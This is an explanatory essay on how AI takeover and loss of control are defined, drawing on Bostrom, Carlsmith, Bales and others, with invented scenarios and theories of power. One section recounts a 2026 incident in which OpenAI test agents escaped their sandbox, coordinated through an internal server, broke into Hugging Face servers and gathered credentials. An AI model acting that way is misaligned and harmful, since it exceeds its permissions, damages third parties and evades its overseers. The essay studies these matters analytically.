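# How AI takeover is defined, and whether it is inevitable or bad

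## What is the dispute about?

In the broadest sense, an AI takeover is a change in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to hold the power or control that humans now hold. Most people who write about the risks of AI use the phrase for a catastrophe in which AI systems that nobody can switch off push humanity aside. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, complained in 2025 that the term is ambiguous. It brings a violent revolution to mind, but read literally it also fits a world in which AI systems receive legal rights and people hire them, openly and fairly, to run society. Barnett thinks such a peaceful takeover would be good.

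The dispute is partly about what "AI takeover" means, and partly about whether a takeover will happen and how to judge it if it does. Writers have mixed these questions together since long before there were computers.

### A short history of the idea

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, that machines would succeed humans as rulers of the earth. People were improving machines every day, he wrote, and would eventually give them something that did the work of an intellect. He called the outcome simply a question of time. He also thought people would probably be better off under machine rule. Machines would treat them about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need humans to build, feed and repair them. He still called for every machine on earth to be destroyed, and added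 that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun.

The letter is partly a joke (it touches on courtship between steam engines), but it claims that machine rule is coming and that it would be comfortable, the two claims Barnett's critics now argue over. The second claim depends on machines needing people, and Butler admitted that this need might end once machines could reproduce without help. He later worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as the historian John Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

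The British mathematician Alan Turing had *Erewhon* in mind when he spoke about thinking machines on BBC radio in 1951. He said that such machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". People often read this line as a warning, but in *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) reads it as satire with a serious purpose. On this reading, Turing was teasing intellectuals who feared for their jobs and standing, and he hoped that learning machines would spread power more widely. In another broadcast that year, Turing did describe machines surpassing people as a danger, though a remote one. He said that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years.

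The modern argument owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. He also argued for instrumental convergence, crediting earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. This is the thesis that some intermediate goals help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent with a goal for the future has a reason to survive until then and to stop anyone from changing the goal. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for nearly everything, which is why the thesis leads to worries about AI seeking power.

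Bostrom was describing reasons, not urges. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, he pointed out, but doing so serves most people's ends. His thesis concerns only what many agents are likely to do, and it leaves open whether they would succeed. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since used decision theory, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, to examine whether the thesis is true.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about successful AI takeover. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, so a program that is superhuman only at chess does not qualify. Bostrom worried that one such system might get so far ahead of everyone else that it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines this as a position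 strong enough for an agent to achieve complete world domination. Whether an agent has this advantage always depends on its opposition, so a technology that someone could have used to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now.

Participants in an online reading group, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), debated how large a lead would give a decisive advantage. One suggested that the United States might have had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to do so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but without such a jump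 he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Bostrom concluded, in a line Gallow quotes, that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently and drastically destroys the prospects for a good future. According to Oxford University Press's description of his book, everything would depend on the superintelligence's goals.

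Later writers' arguments relied on less extreme machines. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divided the concern into six claims. The last two are that AI systems people have lost control over will permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of all six being true by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. He called the estimate highly unstable.

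Ajeya Cotra stated her conclusion in the title of a 2022 paper, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. The claim is conditional on the absence of such countermeasures, and the path she had in mind was to train one powerful neural network on a wide variety of difficult tasks, using human feedback. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published the same year, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems wouldn't need superintelligence to overpower humanity. Human-level skills could be sufficient if there were enough of these systems. He compared the threat to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet attacking civilisation over the internet. If something with such skills and numbers sought to disempower humanity, Karnofsky wrote, "we've got a civilization-level problem". *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*,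 by a self-described non-specialist, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it requires so many copies.

That argument shows at most that AI systems could win. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky addressed why they would try, arguing that they might end up with hostile aims even if their makers had good intentions. Such systems would be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers or users intended. The term also covers small differences. A scheduling program that books too many meetings because its makers rewarded it for full calendars is misaligned, but it poses no risk of takeover.

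### Four cases

These writers mostly describe one kind of event. Four invented cases vary more, so we can use them to see what a given definition includes.

In the seizure case, a company rents out a million copies of a misaligned AI system to armies, banks and electricity grids. The copies have passed every test. One weekend, without warning, they lock out their operators, take over the military command networks of several large states and order the governments to obey. Nobody has agreed to the takeover, and by Monday no group of humans is strong enough to reverse it.

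Nobody breaks a law in the lawful-rise case. Parliaments give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, and some years later to stand for office. The systems are better than people at most work, so over three decades they come to earn most of the world's wealth. Shareholders appoint them to boards, and voters elect them in honest elections. Humans keep their rights and live on dividends, pensions, welfare payments or wages from the few jobs for which customers prefer a person.

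In the nominal-rule case, as today, AI systems own nothing and hold no office, and presidents, judges and chief executives keep their titles and the legal authority to overrule any machine. But AI systems draft the laws, choose the investments and plan the wars. Humans sign off because they no longer understand these matters well enough to object, and because any country or firm that insists on deciding for itself falls behind. Barnett himself sketched something like this in 2023 as his best guess at how AI could go wrong. People would retire and hand over power while keeping their titles, and the AI systems would later stop obeying them.

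The last case is a human coup. A president and a dozen associates command AI systems that obey every order. The systems do the work of soldiers, police officers and clerks, so the president no longer depends on people who might refuse orders. The group cancels the next election and rules everyone else by force. The AI systems never pursue an aim of their own.

The cases differ on facts that people tend to lump together under the word "takeover". Power changes hands by force in the seizure case and the human coup, but not in the lawful rise or under nominal rule. AI systems make the important decisions in every case except the human coup, where a few people make them and almost all of humanity still loses power. The officials in the nominal-rule case could lawfully overrule the AI systems tomorrow, but they don't know enough to do it well, and their rivals wouldn't wait for them.

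### Three questions

The dispute is about what counts as an AI takeover, whether one will happen, and whether it would be bad. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. If a takeover must be violent by definition, then a "peaceful takeover" is a contradiction in terms, and Barnett is wrong before anyone has examined the lawful-rise case. If the definition instead covers any transfer of power to AI systems, people can mistake evidence that the lawful rise is coming for evidence of a coming catastrophe. That conclusion needs a further argument for why the lawful rise would be bad.

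Barnett's own record shows how easily this happens. In 2023 he described a scenario in which humans retire and cede power to AI systems, and said it would end in "disempowerment or extinction" and be very bad. Two years later Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how humans might gradually lose influence to AI, compared that remark with Barnett's newer, more optimistic writing and thought he had changed his mind. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than it seemed. He said he had failed to distinguish power that AI systems take by force, which he thinks is wrong, from power that people hand over willingly, which he thinks is probably good or at least neutral. His explanation may well be sincere, but it doesn't fit his old scenario well, because the handover there is peaceful and the trouble starts afterwards, when the AI systems' values drift.

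Definitions also have practical effects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives an example from space law. In the late 1960s the Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit. A law against AI systems "seizing" power would leave a similar gap for people who mainly fear that humans will rule in name only. The survey also warns that names for future technologies can imply technological determinism, the view that technical and economic forces, rather than choices, determine which technologies a society develops. People who discuss what to do when a technology arrives may then stop asking whether to build it.

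Whether an AI takeover is bad also depends on who loses control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control.

### Who holds what

Bostrom, Carlsmith, Cotra and Karnofsky are closest to the ordinary usage. They mean AI systems that act against human wishes and end up in charge, which they think is a serious possibility and would be a disaster. None of their arguments requires that a takeover be inevitable, and Cotra's title excludes that reading. Leonard Dung, who defends *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, thinks a single powerful agent with no concern for others would plausibly try to take control, as would a human in the same position. If the agents are less united, or care somewhat about others, he finds the result hard to predict.

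Bales uses a narrow definition, on which AI systems must actively seize power. This excludes the human coup, and he mentions separately the possibility that AI will make the world too complex for people to steer. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts the argument that they will and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He mostly leaves open whether a takeover would be bad, and concentrates on what humans would lose: freedom from illegitimate control, the capacity to build a good daily life, or influence over the course of civilisation.

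Barnett defines AI takeover most broadly and judges it most favourably. He and his co-founders believe that full automation of the economy is inevitable. He considers a violent takeover possible but unlikely, and he hopes his work will help bring about a peaceful one.

His critics accept part of this view. Kulveit agrees that power could pass to AI systems without a sudden seizure, but he thinks the result could still be an existential catastrophe. He also denies that the transfer is inevitable, since humanity might learn to coordinate and choose differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher who has debated Barnett, expects that a world driven largely by AI systems would probably be desirable in the end. He is still alarmed by nonviolent takeover, because some such worlds would be much better than others and he thinks the people who create AI systems are responsible for which one they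 bring about.

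## When have humans lost control to AI?

Officials and AI companies who worry about takeover mostly write about "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, gives a widely cited definition. It says humans have lost control if general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in Gruetzemacher, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*).

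The 2025 edition of the same report worded the second half differently, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. Suppose engineers know how to stop a runaway system, but only by cutting off a continent's electricity. The older wording arguably excludes this case because a clear path exists, while the newer wording includes it because taking that path would be extremely costly. Gruetzemacher bases his emergency planning on the difference between costly and impossible recovery. Governments need a plan for containing the system if recovery would be extremely costly, but they can only act beforehand if it would be impossible.

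### The operator's control and everyone's control

The word "anyone" matters because an operator can lose control of an AI system while someone else still has it. We can call loss of control local when the operator responsible for the system can no longer control it, and general when no human can. If a thief steals a model and runs it on his own computers, the company that built it has lost control locally but not generally, because the thief controls it.

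Many definitions in use are local, or can be read that way. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* focuses on whether the human operator can still prevent or undo unwanted outcomes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that even a chatbot getting round one of its own safety rules is technically a loss-of-control event, and quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date".

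One remedy is to grade events by how much harm they cause and how hard they are to stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls an event a deviation if both are low, a bounded loss of control if the harm is great but people can end it, and a strict loss of control only if the harm is both severe and persistent. A takeover would have to be near the strict end.

The choice of definition also affects what researchers look for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defined loss of control from the developer's side and examined 19 studies of behaviour such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a label for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The evidence came from models available up to mid-2025, and the paper deliberately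 excluded cases where people hand decisions to AI systems and then cannot follow what the systems are doing. Its rating therefore bears on the seizure case but hardly at all on nominal rule. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, counts both as loss of control.

Even general loss of control over an AI system need not be a takeover. Singapore AISI reports credible fears among scientists that some AI agents may become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". A program might, for example, copy itself from server to server, earn enough cryptocurrency to cover its running costs and prove impossible to eradicate. Like rats, it would be outside anyone's control without governing us.

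### Control as getting what you set out to get

The rat example suggests that these definitions may be about the wrong thing. People mostly want to control AI systems in order to keep control of other things, such as their food supply, their courts and their own lives. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from this idea in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that writers rarely define control before discussing its loss, and they define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

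Each part of the definition rules out some cases. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. A lottery winner didn't control the win, because luck is not reliable. Control requires setting goals as much as achieving them, so a person who gets everything she wants doesn't fully have control if someone else chose what she wants.

Chin and colleagues think that being in control requires four things, which they call aspects of control. The person or group must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a control loop, in which they repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A thermostat that reads the temperature perfectly still can't keep a house warm in January if the boiler is too small. Finally,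 the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company can plan its routes well and still fail if its drivers have other goals.

AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges keep their authority, and no AI system has the goal of running the court or the ability to do so. But if the judges can't sort real evidence from fake quickly enough, they can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts. The same could happen to scientific journals flooded with fake submissions. On this account, humans can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

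That seems right as a claim about control, but it makes the definition too broad for a takeover. A takeover transfers control, and in the flooded court the judges have lost control without anyone else gaining it. Human loss of control is therefore at most part of a takeover. Under the framework, people can also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them, which will matter for the lawful-rise case.

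### The point of no return

All these definitions describe a state of affairs but leave open when people should start to worry about it. In a short post, *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the date that matters is the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. This point of no return might come years before any AI system holds political power.

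He gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to build their own. Conquest may take years, but it is already too late to prevent. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians won't slow them down. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and little else, but propaganda has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

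The obvious definition of a takeover is visible rule, where AI systems give the orders and have a monopoly on violence. Kokotajlo instead focuses on the point of no return, and if he is right, anyone who waits for visible rule before acting will act too late. But that point is harder to identify than who commands an army. We have to judge what people could still have done, and two well-informed observers might place it ten years apart. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose influence over several years, or that the loss may already have begun, in which case there may be no single day when control was lost.

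People could also pass the point of no return and still avoid a takeover, if the system they can no longer stop turns out to be harmless or its makers abandon it for lack of money. In the persuasion example, AI systems may hold no power at all on the supposed date of takeover. It therefore seems better to keep defining takeover as visible rule, or something like it, and to use Kokotajlo's date for deciding when to act.

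### The Hugging Face break-in

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios, according to Computer Weekly. Five months later, a company temporarily lost control of its AI agents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which work through a task on their own, inside isolated virtual computers, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant for installing software. From 8 July they exploited a flaw in that server to reach the internet, where they searched for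 answers.

Their search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories, and the main compromise took place between 11 and 13 July. The Record reported that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and began containing the agents.

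OpenAI lost control of its agents for about twelve days, though the count could start earlier, since other agents had already reached the internet without permission by 26 May. Hugging Face lost control of some of its own servers for about three days. Both losses were local, and OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time had it understood what they were doing. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to agents that were using a server as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, OpenAI could at least partly sense the problem and could intervene, but the control loop failed at the decision.

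Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could not reliably direct its models, which meets the EU's definition. The incident falls short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition because the measures needed to regain control, a security response and a delay to some training, were substantial but hardly extreme.

The attack was not a takeover on any sensible definition. The agents held some servers and passwords for a few days, but they had no authority over any person, and humans shut them out after realising what was happening. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

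More worryingly, OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts roughly this behavior, and the final goal here was only a test score. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Most of what is publicly known about it comes from OpenAI. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

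### Did humanity ever have control?

Some writers think that talk of losing control is confused. Chin and colleagues cite Lee, who argues that we never had control of AI and so can't lose it. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists who hold that control over society is a fantasy because nobody can command a complex system, such as a political order, from outside. Watson and Brezovec think people can only disturb such a system and see how it responds.

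Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is largely about framing. Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it. Someone who does this and reliably gets the intended result is in control, though imperfectly. A finance minister may be able to keep inflation low without setting the price of bread. If we don't call that control, we have no word for what she loses when her measures stop working.

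The objection is stronger when applied to humanity as a whole, which has no government and rarely decides anything. If technological determinists are right, humanity may have had little control over its course even before AI. Countries did work together to eradicate smallpox, but such cases are rare, and describing humanity as in control until AI systems take over exaggerates how much control it has had.

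Nobody controls the overall direction of society at present, but humanity may still have something to lose. People who dislike where things are going can organise and try to change it. If AI systems were in control, that chance could disappear.

The objection also has little force when applied to smaller units. Individuals control parts of their lives, such as where they live and whom they marry. States collect taxes and defend borders reliably enough that failures are noticeable. How far ordinary people, rather than elites, share in a state's control is a separate question. People can keep control at one level while losing it at another. A pensioner might run her own life well in a country whose government no longer decides anything. Every state might have firm control of its own AI systems while humanity as a whole is unable to stop an arms race between states. And a dictator can increase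 the state's control by taking it away from individuals. A claim that humans have lost control therefore needs to specify which humans, and what they no longer control.

### The four cases

The seizure case is a loss of control under every definition. The company can't control its systems, and by Monday nobody else can either. States have lost control of their armies, and humanity can no longer reverse the change. The point of no return is harder to identify. Until the weekend, people could have removed the systems from the armies and electricity grids, but they had no reason to because the systems had passed every test. OpenAI was in a similar position for part of July, when it had a working switch but didn't understand well enough why it should use it.

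In the human coup, the president's machines obey him, so nobody has lost control of an AI system and neither the local nor the general definition applies. But nearly everyone else has lost control of a great deal, including who governs them. This fits the claim that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and it is a good reason not to call the coup an AI takeover.

Nominal rule is harder to classify because the off-switches still work. Each government could shut down its AI systems tomorrow, so on a narrow reading of the EU's wording it has kept an important part of its control. But it would then have to govern without understanding its own laws or investments, while its rivals kept using their AI systems. Regaining control would therefore be extremely costly, which makes this a loss of control under the 2026 definition. The officials have also largely stopped setting goals, even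 if they like the results the AI systems deliver.

The definitions differ most on the lawful rise. An AI system that owns property and holds office may have no operator, and switching it off might be a crime. No one controls such a system, in the sense that no one controls a free citizen. But voters still choose who holds office. Suppose that after thirty years AI systems hold most of the high offices and own most of the wealth, and a majority of humans want the old arrangement back. If they could vote the AI officials out and change the property laws, and the officials and the AI owners would comply, then humans still have control at the level that matters most. If the vote would change nothing, humans lost control at some earlier date, perhaps without noticing. We can't tell which is true from the case as described, because it includes who holds the wealth and the offices but not what these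 would allow the AI systems to refuse.

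## What kinds of power would humans lose?

Whether AI officials could ignore a human vote depends on how much power they have and what kind it is. Writers on AI risk often don't define power. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* defines it in a footnote as, roughly, anything that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, computers and power stations all fit this definition. The environment matters because money, for example, is useless on a desert island.

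Carlsmith refers readers to a formal version by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as follows:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present situation, and V(s) is the most reward it could collect from there by acting perfectly. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite when γ is close to 1.

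Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Its goal is equally likely to be at the end of the left road or the right road, and it earns 1 point a turn once it gets there. Its power is 1 when both roads are open. This drops to 0.5 if someone blocks one road, and to 0 if someone switches the agent off for good.

An agent can have this kind of power without having power over anyone else. A lone robot on Mars could have a great deal of it, and Thorstad notes that an agent could seek it out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity. So evidence that AI systems will become powerful in this way doesn't yet show that people will lose anything.

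### Power over people and power to do things

Political scientists have often studied power over other people instead. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), defined it roughly as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn when they would have gone straight does have power over them.

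Dahl measured the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays if Dahl does nothing, and a 99% chance if Dahl threatens to fail him. Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, asking politely gives him no power. Each number covers only one means and one kind of response, and Dahl saw no valid way to combine them into a total. For example, he could bring ten students to a Friday exam, and the local police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit, but he thought there was no answer to whether he or the police had more power.

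Other theorists define power as an ability. "Power is capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal", wrote the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). She pointed out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. Peter Morriss likewise treats power as a capacity, which people can have without using it. This is called power-to, as opposed to power-over. Some theorists, including the philosopher Amy Allen, regard power-over as a kind of power-to, the ability to impose one's will on others, while Pitkin thought the two concepts were fundamentally different. On either view, people can gain power-to without gaining power over anyone, for example by learning to swim.

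Power over someone can matter even if nobody uses it. Philip Pettit, who has done most to revive republican political philosophy, holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave is still unfree, because the law allows the master to start whipping him tomorrow. Learning to read the master's moods may reduce his suffering, but it doesn't make him freer. In 1769, Joseph Priestley made the same point about the lightly governed American colonies, arguing that if England could make the colonists pay one penny, it could make them pay their last penny.

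Pettit calls this condition domination. It arises when the people subject to a power have no control over it. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he doesn't dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses the key.

Critics object that "domination" is just an obscure name for the risk of interference. Pettit replies that making a master kinder or limiting his power over others would reduce that risk, but only limiting his power would make anyone freer. On his view, a superintelligent system that treated people well would still dominate them if nobody could restrain it.

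### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales uses these ideas to distinguish the losses that people conflate when they say AI could disempower humanity. He defines domination as being subject to illegitimate power-over. He uses Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach to show that not all power over people is domination. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. But the players consent, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and further their careers, so it would be strange to say that the coach disempowers them.

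Bales's definition of domination includes the word "illegitimate", while Pettit's does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against including justice or legitimacy in the definition, because a theory of freedom would then become a theory of everything that is good for people. To judge whether an elected AI government dominates its citizens, Bales would have to decide whether its power is legitimate, while Pettit would ask who can hold it in check.

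Bales focuses on power that AI systems use against people. He thinks the question of power they hold but do not use is easier to answer. If many capable AI systems controlled armies and the economy, they could very probably dominate people whenever they chose, although some of them might build institutions to restrain the rest.

Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good daily life. People are incapacitated if they can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or find meaningful things to do. Humanity as a whole is disenfranchised when AI systems, rather than humans, make the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales counts any human influence over those decisions as enfranchisement, whether it comes from democratic consultation or a single dictator's whims.

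### Is one side's gain the other's loss?

One quick argument that powerful AI would leave humans powerless is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. On this argument, AI systems will gain power, so others will lose it, probably including humans.

Bales thinks this argument uses "power" in two senses. One party's gain does mean another's loss when the power is power-over, or domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power are about power-to, as Carlsmith's definition makes clear, and one party can gain power-to without anyone losing it, so the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more than before, and so can the patients who recover. Bales also avoids calling power zero-sum, because that would require a common unit in which gains and losses cancel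 out.

A better argument has to explain how humans would lose something because of what AI systems can do. Bales develops two such arguments. In one, AI systems come to rule people, and in the other, they take what people need. Bales assumes in both that AI systems will seek power and get it, which many people dispute, and that their goals will include no concern for human flourishing.

### Ruling people

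AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building a rival. How bad this would be depends on the scope of the systems' goals. A trading program has a narrow goal if it only has to advise on one share within the next minute, and a broad goal if it has to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means.

Systems with narrow goals might hire people at decent wages and keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. They would have power over people, and perhaps dominate them, but those people could still live good lives. A system with a broad goal might extract as much work as possible from people and treat even slight interference as a threat, and this could incapacitate them. It would also have a reason to steer all of civilisation towards its own goal. Bales allows that a coalition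 of systems with narrow goals might still agree to take over if doing so were easy enough, because it would be the quickest way for each to achieve its goal.

The systems' capabilities also have to fall within a certain range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weak systems couldn't rule people, and very strong ones would gain little by it, because they could do the work better themselves and would have nothing to fear from people. If AI improves gradually, it should pass through the zone at some point, provided the zone exists. It may not, since any system strong enough to rule people might already be too strong to need them. Humans might also lose power only for a while, until the systems no longer had a reason to rule them. But Bales points out that systems with no use for people also have one less reason not to harm them.

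Finally, the argument works best if force is more effective than trade. Countries sometimes go to war for what their neighbours produce, but buying it is often cheaper, because war is expensive even for the winner and the aggressor may lose. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, since people could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled or ally with its rivals. Trade can also remove a threat, because both sides lose if trade stops. The evidence from human history is mixed. According to research that Bales cites, trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many countries can make it more likely, because a country then depends less on any one partner.

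Trade can still leave one side weaker. Critics have accused both the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to gain power over other countries. AI systems might use economic pressure and manipulation in the same way. Bales replies that anyone who expects this needs to explain why and how it would happen, which is harder than explaining a military threat. But his comparison with nations is limited, because once AI systems no longer needed human labour, people would have little to sell except property.

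### Taking what people need

AI systems could also disempower people without giving them orders. Whatever their goals, the systems would probably need land, energy, factories and other resources. A better mining technique may leave everyone with more metal, but if the systems stole metal or got to a limited supply first, people would have less. How the systems used their resources would also matter. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz, whom Bales quotes, observed that people who plant trees or poison forests decide what later generations will have to live with.

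This argument doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because the systems don't need humans to obey them. In a version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI neither hates nor loves you, but your body contains atoms it could use for something else. Bales calls the thought chilling but doubts that anyone has shown AI systems will have such insatiable goals. Systems with modest goals need only modest resources, though enough of them could still leave people short.

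AI systems might also take nearly everything but leave people enough to live well. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AI systems might spare Earth out of minimal concern for people, or because humans have weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. People could then run their own affairs and flourish, but they would have no say in how almost all of civilisation developed. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and accepts that some people would not count it as disempowerment.

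Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely powerful AI. The case for expecting such disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems far more capable than humans pursue very broad goals without restraint, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine. Otherwise it is much weaker, and Bales considers the existing arguments for that scenario speculative. Thorstad similarly argues that power-seeking comes in degrees. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity.

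The conclusion that radical disempowerment requires very powerful AI seems right, but the emphasis on broad goals fits one ambitious system better than many ordinary ones. Bales notes that many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise humanity, but sets this possibility aside because it would need its own paper. The lawful rise and nominal rule could both happen this way. The systems would have to be very powerful in total, but none would need a goal beyond its own job.

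### Share and amount

People can lose one kind of power while gaining another. Suppose the world produces 100 units of goods and services a year, all of which go to humans. AI systems then raise output to 20,000 units, and the human share falls to 1%. Humans now get 200 units, twice as much as before. The AI systems get the other 19,800, which is 99 times as much as all humans put together.

If the human population stays the same and prices are stable, the average person can buy twice as much food, medicine and travel, so human power-to has grown. But humans' share of total income matters more wherever people and AI systems compete for the same thing. Suppose both spend a tenth of their income on land, and the market divides the land in proportion to spending. Humans' share of the land would fall from all of it to 1%, even though their income has doubled.

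The same could happen with anything bought to compete with others, such as lobbying, campaign advertising or weapons. The share is therefore a rough guide to who has power over whom, which the website Who Rules America calls distributive power.

In Bales's terms, the example involves disenfranchisement if influence over civilisation roughly follows wealth. It is a smaller version of his galaxy case, with humans comfortable in a small corner of the economy. But people might keep far more than 1% of the influence if only humans could vote and the AI owners obeyed the resulting laws.

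These numbers don't settle whether humans would be incapacitated or dominated. People could be incapacitated even if total human income doubled, because a dozen families could own 190 of the 200 units, or the price of land and housing could rise faster than incomes. With 99% of the world's output, the AI systems would probably have the resources to coerce people. Whether they would do so, and whether any court could stop them, depends on their goals and on institutions, which output figures don't measure.

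### The four cases

The seizure case involves domination on either definition, because the AI systems order governments to obey and nobody has agreed to this or can stop them. Humanity is also disenfranchised once no group of humans can reverse the takeover. Whether people are incapacitated depends on what the systems do afterwards. Daily life in most places may soon return to something like normal if the systems' goals are narrow, but systems with broad goals may take the farmland as well as the armies.

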